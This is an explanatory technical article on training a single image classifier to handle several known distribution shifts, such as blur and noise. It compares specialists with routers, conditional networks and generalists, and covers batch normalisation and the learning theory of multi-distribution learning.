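# Training one network for several known distribution shifts

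## What it means to train one network for several known shifts

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "piano" or "elephant". It works best on photographs that resemble those in its training set. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on sharp, well-lit pictures and puts it in a phone app. The app receives sharp photographs, but also blurred ones from users with shaky hands and grainy ones taken in the dark, many of which the network misclassifies.

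In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned three copies of VGG16, a standard image network, by training each further from its existing weights. One copy was trained on clean photographs, one on an even mix of clean and noisy photographs, and one on an even mix of clean and blurred ones. The noise and blur copies each did well on the distortion they were trained on and poorly on the other. Blur removes fine detail while noise adds fine detail that does not belong to the scene, which may be why training for one helped so little with the other. A developer could keep all three copies and pick one for each photograph, or train a single network for every kind of picture and accept any loss of accuracy.

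The blurred and noisy photographs are examples of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on, with the task unchanged. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, write this as $p(x_t, y_t) \neq p(x_s, y_s)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its label, and the subscripts $s$ and $t$ mark the source (training) data and the target data. Blur and noise mostly change $p(x)$, the distribution of the pictures, and leave $p(y|x)$ alone, since a blurred piano is still a piano. This is usually called covariate shift. Data from a new hospital can differ in more than $p(x)$, because a disease may also be more common among its patients.

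A known shift is one on a finite list that the developer draws up before deployment, and for which training data exist or a program can generate them. In the phone app, the list is noise and blur. Research on corrupted images usually keeps the test corruptions out of training, because Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, define corruption robustness as the ability to withstand unexpected corruptions. A developer with a list deliberately trains on the corruptions in the test, so a good score on them is no evidence of how the network will handle others. In domain generalisation, a developer trains on several sources of data, called domains, and the network has to perform on a domain absent from training. With known shifts, the training data cover the distribution of every test input, so the difficulty lies in fitting all the distributions at once.

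Clean accuracy is accuracy on unshifted test data. Shift identity is which known shift, if any, a test input comes from. Whether the system has access to shift identity matters a lot.

### Three designs

The developer's first option is to keep the specialists, each a network trained for one shift, and add a router, a component that infers shift identity and selects or weights them. Dodge and Karam's router is a small network that looks at the photograph and outputs one weight per specialist. If $p_k(y|x)$ is the probability that specialist $k$ assigns to class $y$, the system's answer is

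$$p(y|x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y|x),$$

with weights $w_k(x)$ that sum to one. A hard router puts all the weight on one specialist, so only that specialist has to run. A soft router blends the outputs, and all of them have to run.

A generalist is one network trained on all the shifts together. It uses all its parameters for every input and receives no extra input identifying which shift is present. It needs the same memory and compute to store and run as a network trained on clean data alone.

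Between these lies the conditional network, which shares most of its parameters and switches or adjusts a small part according to shift identity. Dodge and Karam built one by giving each distortion its own early layers and sharing the later ones. Another way is to attach a small correction to each layer. Deecke, Hospedales and Bilen (2020), in *Latent Domain Learning with Dynamic Residual Adapters*, write a layer of this kind as

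$$x + f(x) + h_d(x),$$

where $f$ is the large shared transformation and $h_d$ a light one that belongs to domain $d$. When $d$ is unknown, their version replaces the last term with $\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(x)$, a blend of a few corrections whose weights $g_k$ the layer computes from the input itself. This puts a little router inside every layer.

With Dodge and Karam's parameter counts, the options for clean, noisy and blurred photographs compare as follows.

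| Design | Parameters stored | Work per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with a router | 404.6 million | the router, plus one specialist (hard) or all three (soft) |
| Conditional network, separate early layers | 150.2 million | the router, the early layers once (hard) or three times (soft), the later layers once |
| Generalist | about 135 million | one pass |

The router has only 98,500 parameters, so nearly all the storage the specialists need goes to three full networks. That may be tolerable for two distortions, but a developer who wants to handle fifteen corruptions would need sixteen networks.

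### Where shift identity comes from

Sometimes the current shift is already known. For example, a user selects a night mode, a medical image file records the scanner that produced it, or a car's rain sensor detects rain. The system then needs no router and looks up the right specialist or small part.

A given label can still be wrong or divide the data unhelpfully. Deecke and colleagues trained their gated network on PACS, which contains pictures of the same classes in four styles (art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches). The gates did not reproduce the four style labels. Paintings and photos tended to activate the same corrections, and the gates grouped one picture of an elephant, labeled as a photo, with the cartoons. Inspection showed that the picture did belong with the cartoons.

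More often the system has to infer from the input which shift is present, and any routing error carries over to the prediction. Dodge and Karam trained their router separately from the specialists. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) describes a system with a longer list of experts, including a clean expert, experts for adversarial perturbations and experts for bad weather. Its developers trained the router and fine-tuned the experts on the same data. A shift is easiest to infer when it leaves an obvious trace, as heavy noise does. Very light noise is harder to detect, but a wrong choice also does less harm there, because the specialists were all trained partly on clean pictures and differ less on nearly clean ones.

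In the remaining case, which is the generalist's, shift identity is unavailable. A generalist's hidden layers could still compute some internal measure of blur and use it, but the generalist has no separate set of parameters to switch to.

Unlike the weather, an attacker can choose whichever shift works best against the network on each image, and keep altering the image until the network fails. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) considers an adversary that selects a perturbation type separately for each input, and another that blends two types. A router gives such an attacker a second target, since an input mistaken for the wrong type goes to the wrong specialist. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, argue that fooling both is difficult because the changes that fool the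 router conflict with those that fool the specialist behind it. They prove this trade-off in theory, and their experiments on two small-image datasets support it. Even so, a shift's identity is less reliable when an attacker can disguise it than when it comes from a rain sensor.

### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation layers in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. These layers are often the easiest part of a network to switch between shifts, and they are also a major reason that networks trained on clean images fail on shifted ones.

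Take one channel of a network, meaning one detector that the network applies at every position of an image, and call its outputs (its activations) over a batch of training images $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The layer computes their mean $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$ and their variance $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$. It then rescales each value and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

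$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. After training, the layer stops computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from batches and uses stored values for the whole training set, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. These stored values are the layer's statistics, and they describe clean images if the training set was clean.

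In a made-up example of what can go wrong, the channel responds to sharp edges, and four clean photographs produce the activations 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 4, so the layer subtracts 4 and divides by 2 (taking $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and ignoring $\epsilon$). Blurring the photographs halves every activation, to 1, 1, 3 and 3, which have mean 2 and variance 1. In many networks the next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

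| Photographs | Statistics | After normalisation | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| blurred | clean | −1.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| blurred | blurred | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| clean | blurred | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 4 |

With statistics from clean images, the blurred photographs all come out as zero, so later layers can't distinguish strong edges from weak ones. The activations contained that information until the wrong subtraction removed it. Statistics from blurred images restore it, but they make the clean photographs come out four times too strong.

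Real networks behave much like this, though less neatly. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the stored statistics. On images with altered contrast, the error was 40.8% with clean statistics and 33.1% with statistics from 1,000 images of the same kind. On clean images, the error was 23.4% with clean statistics and 39.7% with the contrast statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, made the same correction for fifteen corruption types at five strengths each, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Changing a few numbers per channel therefore has a large effect, but it does not repair everything, since the 33.1% error on contrast images is still well above the 23.4% on clean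 ones.

An obvious conditional network therefore shares one set of weights across the known shifts and keeps separate statistics for each. When an image's shift is unknown, the statistics can help identify it. *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a network that stores statistics for each training domain, computes the same quantities for a single test image, and uses them to place the image among the known domains. Another option is to compute new statistics from whatever test images arrive together, which works if they share a shift. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that a batch of 64 images is enough for one type of corruption but gives inaccurate statistics when the test data mix fifteen types. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) likewise finds that updating the statistics can fail when the shift varies between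 images.

A generalist with a single set of statistics need not do badly, because its weights develop around those statistics during training and can compensate for them. Wu and Johnson tested this in an object detector that applies the same layers to features at five different scales, which they treated as five domains. In that detector, using the same type of statistics in training and testing mattered far more than whether they were shared or separate. The detector's average precision, out of 100, was 39.1 with shared statistics in both training and testing, and the same with separate statistics in both. It fell to 34.1 with separate statistics in training and shared ones in testing, and to 2.1 with shared statistics in training and separate ones in testing.

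### Measuring one network against the specialists

Let $a_s(f)$ be the accuracy of network $f$ on shift $s$. If $f_s$ is the specialist for that shift, the gap to the specialist is $a_s(f_s) - a_s(f)$. This is the accuracy the developer gives up by using one network, and it is negative when the single network is better. The drop in clean accuracy is the clean accuracy of the same architecture trained only on clean data with a comparable budget, minus that of $f$. Average accuracy is the mean of the $a_s(f)$, usually weighted by the number of test inputs from each shift, and worst-shift accuracy is the lowest $a_s(f)$.

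Deecke and colleagues' results on PACS give a numerical example of these definitions. The models in all four rows build on ResNet26, a mid-sized image network, and each style counts toward the average in proportion to its share of the pictures.

| Network | Parameters trained | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 24.8 million | 88.77 | 95.97 | 95.95 | 95.83 | 94.44 |
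| Generalist | 6.2 million | 84.42 | 94.66 | 94.98 | 95.42 | 92.91 |
| Corrections switched by given label | 2.6 million | 86.47 | 92.37 | 95.15 | 94.61 | 92.51 |
| Two corrections per layer, blended by inferred gates | 1.4 million | 92.15 | 96.62 | 97.09 | 95.34 | 95.28 |

The generalist's gap is 4.35 points on art but only 0.41 on sketches, which make up 39% of the data. Sketches therefore keep its average respectable, although its worst-shift accuracy is 84.42%. The same authors report a starker case with nine image datasets. These have different classes, so they are not shifts of one task, but the averaging works the same way. Replacing nine specialists with one network lowered the average by only 2.3 points, from 87.01% to 84.73%, but accuracy on the smallest dataset, a set of human actions, fell from 73.00% to 58.25%.

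Worst-shift accuracy overstates robustness when an attacker can choose a different shift for each image. If one attack makes the network misclassify 20% of the images and a second attack makes it misclassify a different 20%, accuracy is 80% under each attack, but the union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both, is only 60%. Papers on corrupted images often report the mean corruption error, for which lower is better. It divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of an older baseline network and averages the results.

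These differences mean little unless the two networks match in everything except the design under test. Schneider and colleagues found that pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images cut one architecture's mean corruption error from 66.6% to 51.7%, about as much as corrected statistics gained for a plain ResNet-50. A specialist with that advantage would beat a generalist without it, and the gap would not measure the effect of sharing. Training time can also skew the comparison. Dodge and Karam's noise specialist saw noisy pictures in half of each batch and their generalist in a quarter, so after the same number of batches the generalist had seen half as many noisy pictures. They trained every network until its error on held-out data stopped falling, which removes most of that handicap.

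The amount of data available for each shift can favour either specialists or a single shared network. A program can blur any photograph, so a blur specialist has plenty of training images. An art specialist on PACS has only the paintings, a fifth of the collection. The gated network beats it on art by more than three points, probably partly because it also learned from the other styles. Gating alone does not explain that lead. On the nine datasets, Deecke and colleagues also trained a version with a single correction per layer, so the gates could not switch between corrections. It averaged 85.65%, against 84.73% for the generalist and 86.46% for the gated network, so about half of the improvement came without switching.

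## When one predictor must lose accuracy and when it need not

A single network can be less accurate than the specialists because its input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and more training cannot fix that. It can also be less accurate because it is too small, had too little training data or was trained badly, all of which a developer can address. Elementary probability shows when the input lacks the necessary information, and learning theory gives some idea of how much data one network needs when the input has it.

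### The best prediction when the shift is hidden

Let $d$ stand for the shift, with "clean" as one of its possible values. A system that knows $d$ can base its answer on $p(y|x,d)$, the probability of label $y$ for input $x$ under that shift. A generalist sees only $x$, so the best it can do is average over the shifts that $x$ might have come from:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_d p(d|x)\, p(y|x,d).$$

This is the law of total probability. The weights follow from Bayes' rule, $p(d|x) \propto p(d)\,p(x|d)$, so they depend on how common each shift is and how likely the input is under that shift. The formula has the same form as a soft router, but the whole right-hand side is a function of $x$, so a large enough network could learn it directly, without a separate router or specialists.

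To classify, the system picks the most probable label. The accuracy it loses on input $x$ by not knowing the shift is

$$L(x) = \sum_d p(d|x) \max_y p(y|x,d) \;-\; \max_y \sum_d p(d|x)\, p(y|x,d).$$

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the same label is the most probable under every shift that could have produced $x$. A heavily speckled photograph meets this condition because we can tell which shift produced it, so one weight is 1, the others are 0, and the sum reduces to an ideal specialist's prediction. We may not be able to tell which shift produced a very faintly blurred photograph of a piano, but "piano" is the most probable label under each candidate, so the weights don't change the predicted label.

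A single predictor must lose accuracy only where the same input calls for different answers under different shifts. Even blur can cause this. A ball that looks smooth and yellow in a sharp photograph is probably not a tennis ball, because the felt would be visible, but in a blurred photograph it may well be one. The same conflict arises when two hospitals draw the line between "healthy" and "diseased" in different places. It also arises with some adversarial perturbations, where robustness to one implies vulnerability to another.

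The formula also gives an upper limit on the accuracy lost. A single network could always imitate a system that predicts the shift from the input and then uses that shift's specialist. Such a system loses accuracy only when it predicts the wrong shift. So if a router can identify the shift from the photograph alone 98% of the time, hiding the shift lowers the achievable accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on average, and usually less, because the specialists often agree.

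### Two shifts that disagree

Suppose shifts A and B are equally common and have the same input distribution. Each input has one correct label under A and one under B, and the two labels match for 90% of inputs.

| What the system knows about the shift | Errors on the contested 10% | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Which shift it is | none | 0% |
| The output of a detector that is right 90% of the time | one in ten | 1% |
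| Nothing | one in two | 5% |

In this example, the inputs contain no information about the shift, so the detector has to use something else, such as a rain sensor. If the inputs did contain information that identified the shift 90% of the time, a generalist could use it too and also reach 1%. The improvement comes from the extra information, and a router is only one way of using it.

Two networks with the same 5% average error can differ in their worst-shift error. A network that always answers as A requires makes no errors under A and errs on 10% of inputs under B, so its worst-shift error is 10%. A network that flips a coin for each contested input errs on 5% of inputs under each shift, so its worst-shift error is 5%.

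A fixed rule can sometimes do as well as the coin by splitting the contested inputs into two equally common halves and giving A's answer on one half and B's on the other. This fails if the contested 10% is a single repeated input. When there are many shifts, each with a different set of contested inputs, a fair split may also be very hard to find, which matters for the theory below.

### How accurate a router has to be

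Let $S$ be a specialist's accuracy on its own shift, $W$ the accuracy of the wrong specialist, and $G$ the generalist's accuracy. A hard router that picks the right specialist a fraction $a$ of the time gives the system an accuracy of $aS + (1-a)W$. This exceeds $G$ when

$$a > a^* = \frac{G - W}{S - W}.$$

Equivalently, the router may misroute at most a fraction $(S-G)/(S-W)$ of inputs, which is the accuracy gap to the right specialist divided by the accuracy lost by using the wrong one. In the two-shift example, $S$ is 100%, $W$ is 90% and $G$ is 95%, so $a^*$ is 50% and any detector better than chance is worth using.

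Real specialists usually lead by less. Deecke and colleagues' PACS averages were 94.44% for $S$ and 92.91% for $G$. If $W$ were 60%, a router would have to be right 95.6% of the time to beat the generalist. If $W$ were 80%, it would have to be right 89.4% of the time. For art alone, where the specialist's lead was larger, 84.9% would be enough even if $W$ were 60%.

The formula assumes that $S$ is greater than $W$ and that all three accuracies refer to the same mix of inputs. $W$ must be an average over the specialists that the router picks by mistake. The formula also assumes that routing mistakes are unrelated to how much harm they do, which is too pessimistic when most mistakes fall on nearly clean images and too optimistic against an attacker who looks for images where a wrong choice does the most harm. A soft router can combine specialists when it is unsure, so it may be worth using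 at a routing accuracy where a hard router is not.

### Losses that a developer can reduce

The difference between a trained generalist's average error and that of ideal predictors that are given the shift is the sum of four parts.

| Part of the difference | Cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule without $d$, against best possible rule with $d$ | Missing information | A sensor, a file header, several inputs from the same shift |
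| Best network of this size, against best possible rule without $d$ | Capacity | A larger or better-suited network |
| Network that best fits the training set, against best network of this size | Data | More or better-balanced examples |
| Network that training found, against the one that best fits the training set | Optimisation | Longer or better training |

The last three also affect a real specialist, which is how a generalist can outperform it. To test for missing information, one can train a separate classifier to detect the shift. If it is nearly always right, missing information can account for very little of the gap. Giving the generalist the shift label and seeing whether its accuracy rises is a weaker test, because the label may help only by freeing capacity that a small network would otherwise use to infer the shift.

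### Learning from k distributions with one right answer

The theoretical work on the data part begins with the case where some classifier in a given class makes no errors on any of $k$ distributions of labelled examples. Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced this setting in 2017 as collaborative PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner may choose which distribution to draw each example from, and with high probability it must return a classifier whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, give the example of $k$ hospitals with different patients that want to share one classifier for a disease.

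The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and is 3 for straight lines that separate points in a plane. Learning one distribution takes on the order of $v/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so $k$ separate learners need $k$ times as many. The 2017 work reduced this overhead from $k$ to order $(\ln k)^2$ for a single shared classifier. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou reduced it further to order $\ln k$, and Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) independently did the same in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*. For a clean condition and fifteen corruptions, $k$ is 16 and $\ln k$ is about 2.8. These overheads omit constant factors and hold when $k$ is not much larger than $v$.

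The basic algorithm of Chen and colleagues is short enough to follow in full:

1. Give every distribution a weight of 1.
2. Draw examples from the weighted mixture of distributions and train a classifier on them.
3. Test the classifier on each distribution separately, and double the weight of every distribution on which it does badly.
4. Repeat for $10 \ln k$ rounds, then return a vote among all the classifiers.

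Each classifier is accurate enough on the mixture that the distributions on which it does badly hold at most a tenth of the total weight. Doubling their weights therefore multiplies the total by at most 1.1 per round. If a distribution got a bad classifier in more than 30% of the $T$ rounds, its weight would be above $2^{0.3T}$, or about $1.23^T$, which would exceed the total by the last round. So at least 70% of the classifiers are good for each distribution, and the vote is accurate on every distribution.

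The saving depends on how freely the learner can choose where to sample next. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, measured this freedom by the number of rounds in which the learner can use its results to request more data. With one round, it needs on the order of $kv/\varepsilon$ examples, the same as separate learners. Three rounds reduce this to about $\sqrt{k}\,v/\varepsilon$, and about $\log k$ rounds achieve the full saving. One distribution may need far more data than the others, and it is not known in advance which one. Haghtalab and colleagues constructed a hard case in which one distribution needs about $v$ examples, roughly $\sqrt{k}$ of them need $v/\sqrt{k}$ each, and the rest need only $v/k$ each. A learner with three rounds can handle the easy distributions, then the intermediate ones, then the hard one, using on the order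 of $v$ examples in total, whereas a learner with two rounds has to skip a step and oversample.

This works well for blur and noise, because a program can generate more examples of whichever corruption the network performs worst on. A developer with a fixed collection of scans from each hospital gets only one round of data.

Wrong labels in the data reduce the saving too. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, kept the assumption that one classifier is best for every distribution, but let a constant share of the labels be wrong. For a single distribution this hardly changes the amount of data. For $k$ distributions, the learner needs on the order of

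$$\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + k \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{v}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

examples, even if it may return a different classifier for each. The extra term comes from checking. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to err 25% of the time, and telling 25% from 26% on a given distribution takes many examples. When $v$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon$, sharing saves nothing and the learner may as well treat each distribution separately.

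### When no classifier is right on all of them

Multi-distribution learning drops the assumption of a perfect classifier. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, define its goal as a predictor $f$ with

$$\max_i \mathrm{err}_i(f) \le \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{OPT} = \min_{h} \max_i \mathrm{err}_i(h),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_i$ is the error on distribution $i$ and $h$ ranges over the class. Group distributionally robust optimisation pursues the same worst-case goal when training neural networks. OPT is the best worst-shift error that one classifier in the class can reach, and if the shifts disagree, OPT already includes the price of the disagreement. A predictor can therefore meet the goal and still be far from the specialists.

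Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao showed in 2022 that this takes at least on the order of $(v+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and gave a matching upper bound for finite classes. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether that many examples are also enough for any class with a finite VC dimension. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) that they are, up to logarithmic factors. Peng reached nearly the same bound at about the same time in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), using a different and much slower algorithm.

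The table gives numerical values for these results with 16 distributions, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Order of the number of examples | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier exists, separate learners | $kv/\varepsilon$ | 1.6 million |
| Perfect classifier exists, one predictor | $(v+k)/\varepsilon$ | 0.1 million |
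| Shared best classifier, some labels wrong | $v/\varepsilon + k\min\{1/\varepsilon^2, v/\varepsilon\}$ | 0.26 million |
| No perfect classifier, separate learners | $kv/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |
| No perfect classifier, one predictor | $(v+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |

Only the comparisons between rows mean much, because the figures are worst-case. Modern networks have VC dimensions far larger than 1,000, yet they learn from much less data than such formulas suggest.

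### Why the predictors are random

The algorithm for the predictor in the last row treats learning as a game in which a learner chooses classifiers and an adversary chooses distributions. In each round of the version by Zhang and colleagues, the learner trains a classifier on the current mixture of distributions, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the distributions on which this classifier has the highest loss. After the last round, the predictor answers each input with a classifier drawn at random from those trained in all the rounds.

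The proof covers only the average over rounds. In the two-shift example, a mixture that leans towards A produces a classifier that answers as A requires. Weight then moves to B, and a later classifier answers as B requires. Each errs on 10% of one shift, but a random draw from a balanced set of them errs on 5% of each. Such a set is impractical to deploy as it stands, because with the constants in the proof, 16 distributions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm would produce more than ten million classifiers.

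Drawing one classifier at random and using it for every prediction does not solve the problem. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with $k$ inputs and $k$ classifiers, each wrong on a different input, where distribution $i$ consists of input $i$ alone. Drawing a new classifier for each prediction gives an error probability of $1/k$ on each distribution, but any single classifier is always wrong on one of them.

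A vote among three or more classifiers would fix that example, and it works in the collaborative setting, where most of the classifiers are good for any given distribution. It can fail when the distributions disagree. If 51% of the classifiers answer as A requires, the vote always answers that way, and B's error returns to 10%. A vote between two labels can be wrong wherever half the classifiers are wrong, so its error can be twice their average. Zhang and colleagues also proved that requiring a single fixed classifier from the original class can take on the order of $kv/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as many as separate learners need.

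Even with more data, choosing the fixed answers can be computationally hard. Larsen and colleagues proved this for distributions that may label the same input differently. Their construction uses pairs of distributions over the same set of inputs, one labeling every input positive and the other labeling every input negative. To keep the error at one half on both, a classifier must answer "positive" on exactly half of the set. Doing this for many overlapping sets at once is a larger version of the fair division in the two-shift example, and it is NP-hard to tell whether a perfect division exists or every division is badly unbalanced. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can therefore always find a near-optimal fixed classifier that is quick both to train and to run, even if it knows the distributions exactly.

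The problem becomes tractable if $p(y|x)$ is the same in every distribution and the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images of a fixed size. Larsen and colleagues' method then picks a random classifier for each possible input and fixes its answer. Over many inputs, good and bad picks nearly cancel out on every distribution. An input that makes up a large share of some distribution could prevent this, so the algorithm first draws samples to find such inputs. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) describes a similar split for a related problem, fixing answers in advance for rare inputs and directly estimating the average label for frequent ones. When $p(y|x)$ is shared, the likelier label for a frequent input is the best answer under every shift. Otherwise there may be no answer that suits every shift, and the predictor must again balance accuracy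 across them.

A shared $p(y|x)$ also makes $L(x)$ zero everywhere. So wherever Larsen and colleagues' efficient method applies, hiding the shift need not reduce accuracy in principle, and any remaining loss comes from the limits of the model class, the data or the training. Exact repeats are rare among photographs, so the hard cases probably seldom arise for them even without a shared $p(y|x)$.

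### The price of matching every specialist

Suppose the shift can be identified from each input, and the developer wants one predictor to match the best classifier for each shift, a stricter goal than OPT. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studied this problem for groups that may overlap and whose membership depends only on the input. The predictor may use different classifiers for different groups, much as a conditional network does. If the inputs have a computable order, as digital files do, the predictor can also be deterministic with the same amount of data, up to logarithmic factors.

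Matching is possible, but it may not save any data. If the groups do not overlap and each makes up a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, Okoroafor's bound for an excess error of $\varepsilon$ within every group is on the order of $v/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ examples. For 16 equally common shifts this is $16v/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for 16 separate learners. The best classifiers for different shifts may have nothing in common, in which case examples of one shift do not help in learning another.

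Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, studied the cases between one classifier for all shifts and a separate classifier for each. They assume that the system knows the shift, and that $m$ classifiers are enough to cover all $k$ shifts, with at least one of them accurate on each. When $v$ is large, the overhead is then on the order of $m \ln(k/m)$ for small $m$, and it rises to $k$ when every shift needs its own classifier. For 16 shifts, the formula gives about 2.8 with one classifier and 5.5 with four. The learner also has to work out which shifts can share a classifier, and Deng and Qiao showed that finding a grouping that fits the training data is NP-hard for three or more classifiers. Blur and noise mostly don't change the correct label, so their overhead should be near the low end of this range, while the overhead for hospitals that diagnose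 by different criteria would be higher.

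## Blurred and noisy photographs

Blur and noise rarely change what a photograph shows, and they are easy to recognise when they are heavy. By the reasoning above, a generalist should lose little accuracy to specialists. Dodge and Karam tested this with VGG16 on four collections of photographs. Caltech101 and Caltech256 contain common objects, Scene67 contains indoor scenes, and the fourth contains 50 randomly selected ImageNet classes. They made noisy pictures by adding a random amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of up to 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and blurred ones by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

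They tested every network at ten strengths of each distortion, plotted accuracy against strength, and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 1.00 means the network classified every picture correctly at every strength, so 0.77 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 77%. These are the scores for the 50 ImageNet classes.

| System | Noise | Blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on clean pictures | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
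| Noise specialist | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Blur specialist | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Generalist | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| All three networks, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All three networks, hard router | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| All three networks, soft router | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The generalist matches the noise specialist and is four points behind the blur specialist. Across the four collections, its gap to the matching specialist ranges from −1 to 5 points and averages 2. Using the wrong specialist reduces performance far more. On noisy pictures, for example, the blur specialist does slightly worse than the network trained only on undistorted pictures.

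Dodge and Karam argue for a router because, they say, a network can adapt to one distortion but not to several at once. Their figures support the weaker claim that a network can adapt to both blur and noise but loses a few points by doing so.

### What the router adds

To train the router, Dodge and Karam first found the three weights that gave the best predictions on held-out pictures for each distortion type and strength. At low strengths the best weights were nearly equal, and at high strengths most of the weight went to the matching specialist. They then trained the router, which has seven convolutional layers, to predict these weights from the picture alone. They had also considered finding the best weights for each picture, but these differed so much between pictures with the same distortion that they were hard to predict.

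The soft router beat the generalist by an average of two to five points, depending on the collection. Some of that lead may come from averaging three networks, which often improves accuracy even when they all had the same training. A fairer comparison would be with the averaged predictions of three generalists, which Dodge and Karam did not test. The hard router uses only one network per picture, so averaging does not explain its lead of one to three points over the generalist.

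The break-even formula from the previous section gives the routing accuracy that a hard router needs. On the ImageNet classes, the right specialist scores 0.72 on average, the wrong one 0.395 and the generalist 0.70, so

$$a^* = \frac{0.70 - 0.395}{0.72 - 0.395} \approx 0.94.$$

The router has to pick the right specialist for about 94% of the pictures. This figure assumes that noise and blur are equally common, that all strengths are equally common, and that every mistake sends a picture to the specialist for the opposite distortion. It also assumes that mistakes are at least as common on the pictures where they do the most harm. Because the specialists lead by only 0.02 and the published scores have two decimals, rounding alone would allow any value from 91% to 97%.

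The hard router scored 0.77 on noise and 0.67 on blur, the same scores that perfect routing between the two specialists would give. It could still have chosen the wrong specialist for many faintly distorted pictures, where the choice hardly matters.

### Where a network adapts to distortion

Dodge and Karam also tried sharing some layers between the branches to save storage. They started each branch from a network fine-tuned on clean pictures, froze the layers to be shared, and trained the remaining layers separately for each distortion. The branches shared their early layers in one design and their later layers in the other, where the router blended the branches' outputs just before the shared layers. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, which hold most of its parameters. The scores below are averages over noise and blur.

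| Design | Caltech101 | Caltech256 | Scene67 | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 | about 135 |
| Three full networks, soft router | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 404.6 |
| Only the last two layers separate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 169.7 |
| Only the first 2 layers separate | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 135.0 |
| Only the first 7 layers separate | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 138.4 |
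| Only the first 10 layers separate | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 150.2 |
| All 13 convolutional layers separate | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 164.4 |

The system with separate convolutional layers and shared fully connected ones beats the three full networks on every collection, using about 40% of their parameters. The shared layers were trained only on clean pictures, so the convolutional layers must have learned to turn a distorted picture into features close enough to those of a clean one for the shared layers to use. The reverse arrangement, with shared convolutional layers and separate fully connected ones, does badly because retraining the last two layers cannot recover relevant detail that the earlier layers have already lost.

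The adaptation extends beyond the very first layers. Separating only the first two layers works much worse than training a generalist, and coming close to the full mixture requires separating about seven.

Dodge and Karam suggest that sharing helped because the fully connected layers could no longer overfit the distorted pictures. This is plausible, since the two Caltech collections provided only 25 training pictures per class. But freezing those layers might have helped the generalist in the same way, and they did not report results for a generalist trained like that. Some of the improvement over the generalist may therefore come from freezing the layers rather than from having separate parameters for each distortion.

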